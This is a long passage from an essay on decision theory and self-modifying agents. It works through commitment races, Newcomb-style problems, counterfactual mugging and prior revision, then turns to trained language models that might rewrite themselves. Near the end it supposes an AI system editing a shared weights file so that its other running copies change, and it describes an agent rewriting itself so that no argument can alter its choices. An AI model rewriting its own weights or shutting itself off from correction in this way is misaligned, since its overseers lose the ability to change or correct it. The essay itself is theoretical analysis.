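*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* had asked how far cleverer agents could escape such races. A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, claimed that they could easily escape them by not simulating each other until each had made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to cases where two sides' commitments overlap slightly, saying that the proposal can keep the overlap from leading to disaster. In the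 energy example, the overlap is the 16⅔ units that both systems claim. Even if the narrower claim is right, the proposal limits the damage from committing too early but doesn't remove the incentive to do so.

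## How the problems an agent expects shape the endpoint

An agent that is choosing a successor values each candidate procedure by averaging how well it would do on the problems the agent thinks its successor may face. An agent joins a commitment race, for example, because it expects rivals that would otherwise commit first. If it expected no such rivals, it could take its time and might not want to rewrite itself at all.

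### Agents with no reason to change

Suppose an agent expects only to grow, insure and sell crops, with nobody predicting its choices, copying it or threatening it. Its acts then matter only through what they cause. A CDT agent in this position gains nothing by rewriting itself, apart from odd cases such as Satan's apple, because CDT will later recommend the same acts that the agent would bind itself to now. An EDT agent gains nothing either, because EDT here values every act just as CDT does. The two agents therefore keep different theories forever, even though they always act alike.

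Some problems give agents following only one of the theories a reason to rewrite themselves, as the ordinary Newcomb's problem does for CDT agents. Yudkowsky devised a converse case called Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and subjects who drink it receive $1,000,000 after the study. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and brings no payment. Each subject then chooses an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90 per cent of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

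When it is time to choose, an agent using EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before it drinks the soda, committing to a flavour gives it no evidence about which soda it will get, so it values a commitment to vanilla at $501,000 and one to chocolate at $500,000. It would therefore pay up to $1,000 to bind itself to vanilla. A causal reasoner would eat vanilla anyway, so it has no reason to bind itself.

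It can be hard to tell whether a world contains predictors in the relevant sense. If other people judge an agent only by its record, CDT does well. A causal reasoner will take one box today if this raises the chance of a full box in the next round by more than 0.1 per cent, because that is worth more than the $1,000 it gives up. But Yudkowsky points out that this can fail if everyone knows there will be five rounds. The agent will take both boxes in the fifth, when its reputation no longer matters. A predictor that understands this will leave the fifth box empty whatever the agent did before, so the agent has no reason to take one box in the fourth round, and so on back to the first. The predictor is now responding to how the agent will choose, not only to what it has done.

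People also judge one another by more than their records. Yudkowsky imagines that the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions. A blush or a stutter can make some difference to such a driver even if the traveller isn't transparent. Soares and Fallenstein note that the same thing can happen to an artificial agent wherever others know how it decides and act on what they expect it to do.

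Yudkowsky argues that no minimum amount of influence is needed. If a predictor does better than chance by even one part in ten thousand, CDT slightly miscalculates expected utility. But it can still choose the right act. At an accuracy of 0.5001, taking one box has an expected payoff of $500,100 and taking both has an expected payoff of $500,900, so a causal reasoner that expected only this predictor would have no reason to change. The error matters more when the agent chooses an amount, such as how much money to put into each strategy, because even a small error then slightly changes the amount it chooses. Yudkowsky also allows that there would be a threshold if taking account of such influences used resources.

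### Imitating a timeless decision-maker

Yudkowsky claimed in 2010 that a causal or evidential agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate an agent that uses timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, "on a large class of problems". These are decision-determined problems, where payoffs depend only on the sort of choice an agent makes in decisions it actually faces. The agent must also expect such a problem, think about it in advance, and not value its way of thinking for its own sake.

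His argument uses an imaginary agent called Gloria. She knows exactly how each possible choice in a decision-determined problem leads to outcomes, including through other people's forecasts, and she makes the choice with the best expected result. By construction, no other agent does better on these problems. A causal reasoner called Reena learns that she will face one of them, but not which. Changing herself now will change both what she later does and what a predictor will later find when it examines her. When she plans ahead, she therefore considers everything that Gloria considers when choosing, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do. If she might meet such problems without warning, she resolves to do this in every one she ever encounters.

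When Elan, the paper's evidential reasoner, compares algorithms in advance, he considers only the outcomes he expects from each. He rates two algorithms equally if they always earn the same, even if one makes choices that are bad news when it makes them. So he too is willing to become an agent that eats vanilla.

Reena's last resolution covers more cases than her reasons support. It includes problems in which the predictor has already made its forecast, and under CDT she would write an exception for those, as with the 6:59 scan.

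Higher stakes do not change this. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a black hole is heading for Earth. The transparent box holds a device with a 5 per cent chance of deflecting it, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a device with a 99 per cent chance. A causal agent who first considers the problem after the predictor has left agrees that changing in advance would have been better, regrets that it is too late, and takes both boxes. An evidential parent can imitate Gloria in more cases, because its decision to rewrite itself may be evidence about a forecast made earlier.

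Outside the class, a parent may want something other than its own theory or an imitation of a timeless agent. If the parent foresees a counterfactual mugging in time, it will install a policy of paying, but a timeless agent that updated on seeing heads would refuse.

### A world with both predictors and punishers

Changing oneself may be costly in itself, and it may please one predictor while angering another. Suppose a parent gives a chance f to meeting Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor that scans it after the rewriting. It gives a chance e to meeting a punisher, who also examines it after the rewriting and fines it K dollars if it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Rewriting itself costs c. For a causal reasoner, the options are worth

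Rewrite to take one box: 1,000,000f − Ke − c

Keep CDT: 1,000f

It therefore rewrites itself when

999,000f > Ke + c

With no punisher and a rewriting cost of $100, the agent rewrites itself if f is above about one in ten thousand. An evidential reasoner already takes one box, and rewrites itself to take both when Ke > 999,000f + c. The table assumes a 1 per cent chance of Newcomb's problem (f), a rewriting cost of $100 (c) and a fine of $1,000,000 (K).

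| Chance of the punisher | One-boxing compared with two-boxing, before any rewriting cost | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,990 better | rewrites itself, takes one box | stays as it is, takes one box |
| 1% | $10 worse | stays as it is, takes both | stays as it is, takes one box |
| 2% | $10,010 worse | stays as it is, takes both | rewrites itself, takes both |

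In the first and last rows, the two agents end up behaving alike, but their shared behaviour differs between the rows. In the middle row, they agree about what each policy is worth, but the difference is too small to make changing worthwhile, so each keeps its existing behaviour. The first and last rows also show that two causal reasoners can end up behaving differently if only one of them expects to meet the punisher.

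The calculation would change if the agent could tell the cases apart. If the punisher asked only what the agent would do on Fridays, and Newcomb's predictor never came on a Friday, the causal reasoner could install a program that takes one box on every day except Friday. It would then avoid the fine and still earn the million.

### Narrow patches and general rules

An agent that foresees one particular problem may need to change very little about itself. In Yudkowsky's example of the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two labelled boxes by taking the one that comes first alphabetically. The superintelligence monitors the agent's thoughts, so taking the right box for another reason doesn't help. The agent can save its daughter by rewriting itself to use the alphabet when it faces two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on 3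 July 2109, and to maximise expected utility in every other case.

A narrow patch covers only the problems that the agent writing it anticipated. A causal reasoner that has patched itself for Newcomb's problem will still break its promise to pay Parfit's driver. It can add a second patch when it learns of this problem, but that will be too late if the driver has already judged its character. A general rule adopted earlier would have been in place when the driver made that judgment.

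Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of Newcomb's problem, which either a $100 patch or a $600 general rule would handle. The parent also gives a chance u to some other problem that it can't describe in advance, where it expects the general rule to gain an extra $50,000. The general rule is worth the additional $500 if 50,000u is more than 500, that is, if u is above 1 per cent. A parent that is confident it has listed all the problems ahead will prefer the patch.

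A general rule can also do harm that a patch would avoid, because it covers more behaviour that a punisher could object to. It is harder to write than Reena's resolution suggests, since Gloria needs full knowledge of a problem in which only the agent's choices matter. Yudkowsky notes that the real Hitchhiker doesn't qualify unless the driver is an ideal predictor, because some people may blush more than others depending on how they reason, and some wrongly believe they are trustworthy. A rule for such cases has to determine how much of the driver's judgement depends on the choice itself, which is part of what a full decision theory would have to explain.

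### Agents that can inspect each other

A parent that expects agents to inspect each other can reverse its choice of which agent to deploy. In the Alice and Bob case, Alice deployed an agent that never pays, but Finnveden says the updateless agent would have been much better if the two agents could inspect each other. He gives no figures for this comparison, but they can be calculated from his payoffs of $1 to pay and $10 to receive.

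An updateless agent that sees a defector doesn't pay it, since nothing would come back. If it sees another updateless agent, it pays, because the other will almost certainly do the same. Alice still thinks Bob equally likely to deploy either kind, so her options are worth

Deploy the updateless agent: ½ × ($10 − $1) = $4.50

Deploy the defector: $0

Without inspection, the expected value was $4 for the updateless agent and $5 for the other. If the agents can inspect each other with probability i, the updateless agent does better on average when 4.5i + 4(1 − i) > 5(1 − i), which holds when i is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

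A causal Alice with the same beliefs would get the same figures. The agent she deploys affects what Bob's agent sees, so she can prefer the cooperator without any correlation between her choice and Bob's. Causal and evidential reasoners therefore have more reason to install the same kind of successor when they expect others to examine it.

### Lizard worlds

An updateless agent's expectations come from its prior, and it keeps using them even after evidence contradicts them. Demski's lizards exploit this by rewarding agents that behave as an updateful theory recommends. Let w be the prior probability of being in the lizards' world rather than on Earth, where Omega offers its usual bet. The lizards give L dollars to any agent that would refuse to pay Omega. Paying has an expected value of $45(1 − w) and refusing has an expected value of $wL, so the agent refuses if L is above 45(1 − w)/w. This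 threshold is $4,455 if w is 1 per cent and about $45 million if w is one in a million.

An agent that has to learn what sort of world it is in needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds. Some of these may offer very large rewards. One reader objected that for every world where somebody rewards updating, there may be another where somebody punishes it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the danger, but he doubts that the rewards and punishments all cancel out. He still expects that in many situations an agent with a broad prior would act more for the sake of these strange worlds than on what it knows about its own world.

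Agents that update can have a similar problem. A Bayesian might believe that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. But once an agent that updates learns that it is on Earth, it no longer takes the lizards into account.

This can reverse the usual contrast between CDT's successor and an agent that was updateless from the start. Suppose L is $10,000 and w was 1 per cent in both agents' priors. A causal reasoner that rewrites itself after learning it is on Earth ignores the lizards. If Omega has not yet studied it or tossed the coin, it values paying at $45 and binds itself to pay. The agent that was always updateless still takes the lizards into account and refuses. The causal reasoner would also have made itself refuse if it had rewritten itself before it knew which world it was in.

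### Whether unfair problems should count

Yudkowsky and Soares set aside problems that punish agents for using a particular theory. If someone can define fairness satisfactorily, they hope to find a theory that does at least as well as every rival on all fair problems. They say they could not construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT does worse than a rival.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) shows how to construct, for any decision theory XDT, a problem in which another agent can do better than XDT's followers. An agent must take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while an agent that takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT permits only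 the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while an agent that takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If XDT permits either, the opaque box is again empty, and no agent does better than one that always takes the transparent box.

Nobody in this problem needs to examine the agent or know which theory it follows. Every agent faces the same boxes, and the payoff depends only on which one it takes. Skalse notes that causal theorists can object to Newcomb's problem because the predictor offers one-boxers richer options, but that this objection doesn't apply here. Anyone who wants to exclude the problem as unfair needs another principle.

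Suppose XDT permits only the transparent box, and an agent that follows XDT rewrites itself in advance to take the opaque box. XDT still permits only the transparent box, so the opaque box contains $2,000. A follower that had not rewritten itself could take the opaque box only if XDT permitted it, and would then find the box empty. Both agents take the opaque box, but only the first gets the money. For an agent that follows XDT, the problem therefore breaks the fairness condition of Demski and colleagues, which requires policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. For an agent whose choices don't affect what XDT permits, the problem satisfies the condition. Whether a problem is fair would then depend on which agent faces it, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use fair problems to rank theories.

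Skalse considers two other replies. One is that followers of different theories don't face the same problem, because each knows its own theory and so has different beliefs about the opaque box. But this would also rule out comparing causal and evidential reasoners who can foresee their own choices on Newcomb's problem. The other is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing by choosing the opaque one. What is rational would then depend on which theory an agent already follows, and Skalse suspects that this reply is equivalent to the first.

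Caspar Oesterheld, quoted in *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives*, doubts that there is any neutral way to compare decision theories. He writes that there is no agreed measure of which theory does better even on a single problem, and that finding one is probably as hard as choosing a theory.

A parent scores its candidates by its own expected utility, so it doesn't need a neutral measure, and it can't leave out a punisher just because the punisher is unfair. If it gives the punisher a 2 per cent chance, it has to count the expected fine against one-boxing. Yudkowsky accepts this about individual agents. If a superintelligence threatens to wipe out an agent's species unless it adopts an algorithm that chooses by alphabetical order, he thinks the agent should do so, and he would think less of an algorithm that refused. But he denies that this counts against the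 algorithm the agent gave up. Excluding unfair problems is therefore reasonable when judging how well a theory makes decisions, but not when predicting what its followers will turn into.

How much an unfair problem changes the endpoint depends on what the punisher looks for. If it only searches an agent's code for a known theory, the agent can install a differently written program that makes the same choices. If it fines a kind of behaviour, as in the mixed case above, the agent may have to give up that behaviour. An agent also has a reason to change if it faces Newcomb's problem, which some causal theorists call unfair. Yudkowsky asks them, "what is the use of objecting that real life is unfair?" A causal reasoner that expects a driver to read its face will want to change itself, whether or not it thinks the driver ought to look.

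## Rewriting oneself for gain and being persuaded by argument

A causal reasoner can rewrite itself to get a ride from a driver who reads faces and still be sure that CDT is the right theory of how to choose. Another causal reasoner might study the case for FDT and conclude that CDT is wrong. Both stop following CDT, but for different reasons, and they then act differently in some problems.

A reasoner that rewrites itself for gain uses CDT up to and including the choice of its successor. A reasoner persuaded by argument has changed its mind about what makes a choice right, and would have done so even with no chance to rewrite itself and nothing to gain.

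Newcomb's problem can distinguish an agent that rewrote itself for gain from one that was persuaded of FDT if the predictor scanned the agent before the change and foresaw everything it would go through afterwards. The agent that rewrote itself takes both boxes, because it wrote in an exception for scans made before the change. The persuaded agent takes one box, because the predictor modelled the reasoning it now uses. If the scan comes after the change, both agents take one box, so the test doesn't distinguish them. The test also fails if the predictor looked only at how the old program would choose. The predictor would then have forecast two-boxing whatever the agent later came to believe, so the persuaded agent takes both boxes too.

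An evidential reasoner needs a different test, because its successor one-boxes after an early scan either way. Suppose it learns that Omega's coin landed heads and then hears of the deal, all before it changes. It will refuse to pay if it rewrites itself for gain, but pay if it is persuaded of UDT. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* says that powerful agents would choose to stop updating for future decisions, but finds no strong reason for them to undo updates they have already made. They would have such a reason if they came to believe that updating was a mistake.

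### Should a correct theory recommend itself?

Some defenders of FDT and UDT think that when a theory leads its followers to replace it, this is evidence that the theory is wrong. The argument needs four premises:

1. A decision theory should cover every choice an agent can face.
2. Whether to keep or replace one's decision procedure is such a choice.
3. On some fair problems, an agent that makes this choice by CDT installs something else.
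4. If a theory is correct, the procedure it would have an agent install for a problem is also the right way to choose in that problem.

It follows that CDT is not correct. EDT fails in the same way on other problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents have no such reason to rewrite themselves, because they already act as they would have committed themselves to act. In their example, an FDT agent that has just received a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT for a moment so that it could pay, because it expects that a decision procedure that allowed such switches would attract more blackmail. They conclude that FDT is, as far as they know, stable on fair problems.

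Demski imagines a critic who makes a version of the argument, objecting that any agent that updates has an incentive to make itself updateless. Demski replies that an agent with a very broad prior may want to rewrite itself because it is ignorant, in which case its wish is poor evidence about which theory is correct.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, and premise 3 follows from the calculations for Newcomb's problem, but premise 4 is disputed. Even if it is true, it can only rule theories out. It can't show that a theory is correct, since the rule of choosing by alphabetical order also recommends itself.

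Some people use the argument to accuse the agent of dynamic inconsistency, which means making a plan and then failing to carry it out. But a reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* pointed out that an agent can avoid this through what philosophers call sophisticated choice, where it works out what it will want to do later and makes only plans that it will follow. Such an agent never plans to pay Omega, so it never breaks a plan to pay. Wei Dai replied that before the toss, this agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could. He called the property it lacks "self-endorsement".

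Soto defined a stable theory as one that always acts as it would if it could bind itself to a plan. The reader thought this begged the question and asked whether instability in this sense was a fault at all. Premise 4 assumes without argument that it is.

### The reply from rational irrationality

Causal theorists can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly and obviously irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, though what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit called a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that people should make themselves believe some other theory, and denied that this shows the theory is false.

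On this view, a causal reasoner can rationally make itself a one-boxer before the forecast, even though one-boxing afterwards is still irrational. Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, held that problems like Newcomb's punish rational behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares summarise James Joyce's version as saying that we shouldn't think less of an agent for landing in a situation that penalises rational dispositions.

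They answer that the complaint has force only against a theory already known to be bad. If a predictor rewards choosing by the alphabet, nobody infers that the alphabet is a good guide, because it gives bad answers nearly everywhere else. They think the smoking lesion independently shows that EDT is flawed. But FDT has no such record, so calling one-boxing irrational assumes what the causal theorist needs to prove. (A causal theorist could say the same of any argument that treats the size of an agent's winnings as proof of its rationality.)

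Yudkowsky and Soares also use a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which someone offers a causal reasoner two binding commitments: to take one box, starting before the forecast, and to refuse to smoke, starting before the cancer spreads. The reasoner accepts the first because it makes the million more likely. It rejects the second because it would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving its health. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters for decisions. The causal theorist can agree, because a commitment made before the forecast affects the forecast, whereas the later choice of boxes does not.

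Wolfgang Schwarz goes further in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He argues that an agent's best plan and its best individual acts can differ without any fault in its decision theory. He uses a two-stage example that Ahmed calls Newcomb Insurance. The agent first chooses whether to take only an opaque box or also a transparent one, which is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. Before seeing what is in it, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

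| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that compares whole plans by their effects will not bet "accurate". Whatever the forecast was, taking two boxes and betting "inaccurate" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "accurate", and taking one box and betting "inaccurate" pays $50 more than taking two boxes and betting "accurate". But once the agent has chosen its boxes, it is almost certain that the predictor was right, so it should bet "accurate".

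Schwarz sees nothing wrong with this. While choosing boxes, the agent has no direct control over its later bet, so it should treat that bet like another person's act. Two prisoners who both defect could have done better with a different pair of acts, but neither could have brought that pair about. Comparing whole plans treats the agent as if it controlled both choices at once.

In Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, the agent settles into the best state in which it has no reason to change its mind. In this example, it takes one box, bets "accurate" and expects $125. If it could choose a whole plan in advance, it would stay undecided between the two plans that bet "inaccurate" and would expect $75, assuming the predictor can't foresee how its indecision will end. So an agent doesn't always gain by following the plan it would have chosen in advance, and a theory on which it would follow that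 plan isn't necessarily correct.

How serious a problem self-effacement is for CDT depends on what a decision theory is for. If CDT is a standard for judging acts, it can be true even though agents do better by not using it, much as a correct account of sleep may imply that people shouldn't think about falling asleep. Self-effacement is more serious if CDT is meant as the design of an agent that can rewrite itself, because the agent will discard the design when it gets a suitable chance.

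### What the persuaded agent has to accept

A case called Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, shows how much agents must accept if they are persuaded by FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. It can see a live bomb in the left box, and taking that box means burning to death. The right box is safe but costs, say, $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that the agent would take the right one. If it had predicted that the agent would take the left box, it would not have put a bomb there. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

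Before the forecast, even a causal reasoner would bind itself to take the left box, unless it valued its life at more than $10²⁶. Doing so would almost certainly save it $100, at a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of death. A causal reasoner that sees the bomb and hasn't bound itself takes the right box. In the same position, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. The two theories therefore recommend the same binding before the forecast, but different choices for an agent that sees the bomb without having bound itself.

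MacAskill notes that academic decision theorists take FDT less seriously than people in the rationality community do. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's account is wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he reports that he refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and that the editors rejected it.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some of FDT's conclusions are odd, such as refusing to pay a blackmailer even after the letter has arrived. A critic might say that FDT agents are deluded in believing they control mathematical functions and past events. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in a deterministic world the same objection applies to a causal reasoner, which can perform only one act but still compares acts it will not perform. They argue that if it is an error to imagine a function giving a different output, it should also be an error to imagine a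 deterministic machine acting differently.

Their case of Death in Damascus uses a causal reasoner's own beliefs against it. Death, a perfect predictor, tells an agent in Damascus that he will come for it tomorrow. He has already written down where he will find it. The agent can stay or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000, and it values survival at $1,000,000. If it expects to stay, Aleppo looks safer, and if it expects to flee, Damascus does. Under a procedure that Joyce endorses, it settles on a 50.05 per cent probability of staying. It then values each option at

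Stay: 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Flee: 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,500

Now somebody offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1, which even Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide gives an even chance of survival and an even chance of paying for the journey, which together are worth $499,500 before the price of the coin. CDT calculates that the coin isn't worth buying and recommends refusing it, even though the agent already believes that Death will certainly find it without the coin and that it has an even chance of living with it. Yudkowsky and Soares take this mismatch between the agent's beliefs and its calculations as a further reason to doubt CDT.

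A causal reasoner that could rewrite itself would make itself buy the coin if Death had not yet looked, but would leave itself unchanged if Death had already looked. An agent that had accepted the argument would buy the coin in both cases.

### Can a causal reasoner change its mind?

An agent that strictly follows CDT may be unable to act on such an argument. The CDT formula uses probabilities, causal relations and utilities, and has no term for the belief that CDT is mistaken. The agent could therefore become certain that FDT is correct and still take both boxes.

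An argument could still change the agent's behaviour indirectly. For example, Neal's argument could lead the agent to believe that it may be the predictor's simulation. Or the agent might want, for its own sake, to choose as the correct theory recommends. If neither is the case, something outside the formula has to decide which formula to use. In a comment on his own post, Soto argues that we can't just use a decision theory to pick the correct one. People rarely face this difficulty in full, because someone torn over Newcomb's problem isn't strictly following any of these theories.

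An agent could instead divide its confidence among decision theories. In 1993, Nozick pointed out that people who are sure of their answer to Newcomb's problem may change it if the sum in the transparent box changes. For example, they might leave $1 behind but take $900,000. He proposed giving some weight to both the causal and the evidential value of an act. MacAskill has since argued that agents should treat uncertainty about decision theories much like uncertainty about the world.

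Suppose an agent gives EDT a credence of e and CDT the rest, the transparent box holds b dollars, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. By EDT, one-boxing is better by 980,000 − b. By CDT, two-boxing is better by b. The agent takes one box if

e(980,000 − b) > (1 − e)b, that is, if e > b/980,000

With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, any credence in EDT above about 0.1 per cent is enough to make the agent take one box. With $900,000 there, it needs about 92 per cent. An argument that raises its credence in EDT from 0.05 per cent to 1 per cent therefore makes it switch to taking one box in the ordinary problem, although it still thinks CDT is almost certainly right. Taking one box in the early-scan test likewise doesn't show that an agent is convinced of FDT, because it may have only a slight doubt about CDT.

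The calculation assumes that a one-dollar advantage according to CDT counts as much as a one-dollar advantage according to EDT, and it is not obvious how to compare the two. An agent could avoid the comparison by simply following the theory it found more likely, but it would then ignore how much is at stake. The rule for combining theories is also open to doubt, and any further rule for dealing with that doubt would be open to doubt too. Nozick thought that both kinds of value might deserve some weight in their own right, so he did not treat his weights only as measures of uncertainty.

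### How an early rewrite shuts out later argument

A causal reasoner that is certain of CDT has a reason to protect itself from being persuaded otherwise. Suppose a predictor has already scanned the reasoner, and the reasoner thinks there is a chance r that it will be persuaded of FDT before it chooses its boxes. It believes persuasion would make it leave $1,000 behind and could not affect what is in the opaque box, so it would pay up to $1,000r to avoid hearing the argument. It can get the same protection by rewriting itself so that no argument about decision theory affects its choice.

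An agent that is undecided between CDT and EDT would instead wait before committing to a choice. Suppose it gives each theory a probability of one half and expects to learn which is correct before it has to choose. If it commits now, it will commit to taking one box. By waiting, it can take both boxes if CDT turns out to be correct, so waiting is worth an extra ½ × $1,000 = $500.

Once a parent that is certain of CDT has installed a successor, the successor treats a good argument against CDT as just another observation. Its policy may prescribe a response to the argument, but the parent chose that response using CDT. The successor also keeps its parent's prior, even if later reflection shows that prior to be foolish. Dai's dilemma makes this more likely, because a parent that waits for better arguments may lose to rivals that have already committed.

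### Revising the prior

Open-minded updatelessness, which had Alice swerve once she thought of the crazy predictor, is an attempt to keep some of these questions open. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent might revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility and also when it finds better principles for setting priors. The second kind of revision would be closer to being persuaded by philosophical argument.

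They don't settle which principles it should use. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities fixed. If Alice thought a cautious predictor four times as likely as a reckless one, and now gives a crazy one a probability of 50 per cent, the others get 40 and 10 per cent. Critics object that discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Learning that crazy drivers exist, for example, might make reckless drivers seem more common. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson disputes the widespread belief that orthodox Bayesianism can't accommodate new possibilities and so has to be amended.

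A reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent loses nothing in the relevant sense, because it follows the policy that would have been best by the prior it now believes it should have had. When it commits, it recognises that its awareness is limited and defers to what it will understand later.

This revision changes the prior, but not how the agent uses it. An updateless CDT agent that revised its prior in this way would still judge policies by their effects and defect against an exact copy. To be persuaded of FDT, it would also have to be open-minded about the rule it uses to score policies.

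Demski argues for open-mindedness from the position of people building an updateless AI. Suppose they know exactly what they value and only have to choose the AI's prior. To keep the lizards from swaying it, they would rather give it their own prior than a very broad one, but they don't know exactly what their own prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI will be able to work out which is right. If the wrong one would lead to catastrophe even with only half the weight, the builders would want the AI to learn which is right and update on the answer.

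A reader thought that ordinary UDT could already do this. If one envelope holds $100, the other brings a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which, an updateless agent will do the calculation before opening one. Demski replied with the example of an agent that thinks it equally likely that rainbows are valuable or that puppies are. It will learn from evidence which of these two worlds it is in. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are.

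| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each values both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Rainbows in the rainbow world, puppies in the puppy world | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to find out which world the agent is in and act accordingly. In the last column, the agent makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters, because under the rainbow hypothesis, what happens in the puppy world matters too. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". He thinks that candidate priors can interfere with one another in a similar way, and that the troublesome ones are hard to exclude in advance.

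Demski imagines a critic who insists that an agent must trust its own prior, because that prior is the most accurate description of the world the agent can give. Demski answers that Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing in detail what they are, and can think the same of her own future beliefs. He concludes that people are trying to find out which prior is correct, not just which one they have.

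### Is any revision safe?

Soto objected that nobody can tell, in general and in advance, which updates are safe. Demski wants an agent to update on which beliefs it endorses, but an agent's endorsement is another fact about the world, and somebody could punish agents for responding to it. If an agent drops its old prior when it finds itself in a costly mugging, it loses the advantage of being updateless. In Soto's view, an agent must either update and risk learning something that harms it, or keep its old prior forever.

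A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* defended open-mindedness on this point. The reader argued that if the agent knows of a specific reason why revising its prior would be harmful, and finds that reason likely enough, open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend stopping. If the agent knows of no such reason, assuming that revision does more harm than good would be arbitrary.

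Demski was willing to assume, for the sake of clean results, that nobody punishes this kind of updating, as long as the resulting theory also copes "somewhat sanely" when somebody does. He also thought an agent could get part of both benefits. In a shorter version of his weekly mugging, with the same sums, it starts with $500 and Omega comes only five times. If it pays n times, it ends up with

After tails: $500 − $100n

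After heads: $500 + $10,000n

An agent that maximises expected money at even odds pays all five times and is left with nothing after tails. Demski instead imagines the two branches bargaining, and chooses the number of payments, n, that maximises the product of the agent's final sums in the two branches. The product is 6,150,000 for n = 2, 6,100,000 for n = 3, and smaller for any other n, so the agent pays twice. It then has $300 after tails and would have had $20,500 after heads.

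Soto answered that this spreads the choice over several requests but doesn't remove it, since the agent must still either update or not at each one. Demski saw no conflict between Soto's point and his own claim about the series as a whole.

They also disagreed about what kind of research should follow. Soto thinks no general solution exists, and would rather study the priors people actually have and when those priors are likely to lead them into a trap. Demski wants to know what kinds of AI people should build. He expects researchers can make the general theory's assumptions more realistic while keeping its essential picture, much as general relativity preserved most of Newtonian gravity's predictions.

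## AI systems that first reflect after long training

Before a large language model can discuss Newcomb's problem, its developers have trained it on an enormous amount of text and usually on many practical tasks. By the time they release it, they have often copied it many times and published reports on how it behaves. If such a system could then rewrite itself, it would do this much later in its history than most of the agents discussed so far. Its successor would depend on what had happened by then and on which decision theory, if any, it had learned in training.

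### What is fixed before the first rewrite

After long training, the beliefs that become the successor's prior include many facts. Suppose Omega says it would have rewarded the system if a past election had gone the other way, and asks for $10. If the system has read who won, both a causal and an evidential parent will install a policy of refusing. Late reflection also has an advantage, because a system that already knows it is on Earth will ignore Demski's lizards.

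Many copies of the system may already be running when it rewrites itself. If it edits only the program on its own machine, the other copies stay the same and count as made before the rewrite. If it edits a file of weights that the other copies will load, it causes them to change, so they don't count as made before the rewrite.

Other people and programs will also have formed expectations about the system from its earlier versions. Some will have read its developers' reports, and anyone who kept old weights can run them again.

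### A start near CDT

A causal parent installs cooperation only with the instances that its rewrite will change. Suppose its successor will play the copy dilemma described earlier against other instances, and a share s of them will load the new file. If the successor can tell which ones have done so, it cooperates with those and defects against the rest. If it can't, cooperating gains 1 against an instance that has loaded the file and loses 1 against one that hasn't, so the parent values cooperation above defection by

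s × 1 − (1 − s) × 1 = 2s − 1

It therefore installs cooperation if more than half of the instances will load the file. If only a fifth will, it installs defection, even if all the others are about to consider the same rewrite for the same reasons.

The successor also ignores forecasts that the rewrite couldn't affect, and there are more of these forecasts the longer people have studied the system before the rewrite. Anyone who has kept the old weights may be able to use Retro Blackmail against the successor.

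### A start near EDT

An evidential parent can take account of old copies and old forecasts, provided that its own choice is evidence about them. Let d be the amount by which installing the cooperative policy raises the probability that the other party has cooperated, or has forecast cooperation. With the payoffs used so far, the parent installs

- one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if d is above 0.001;
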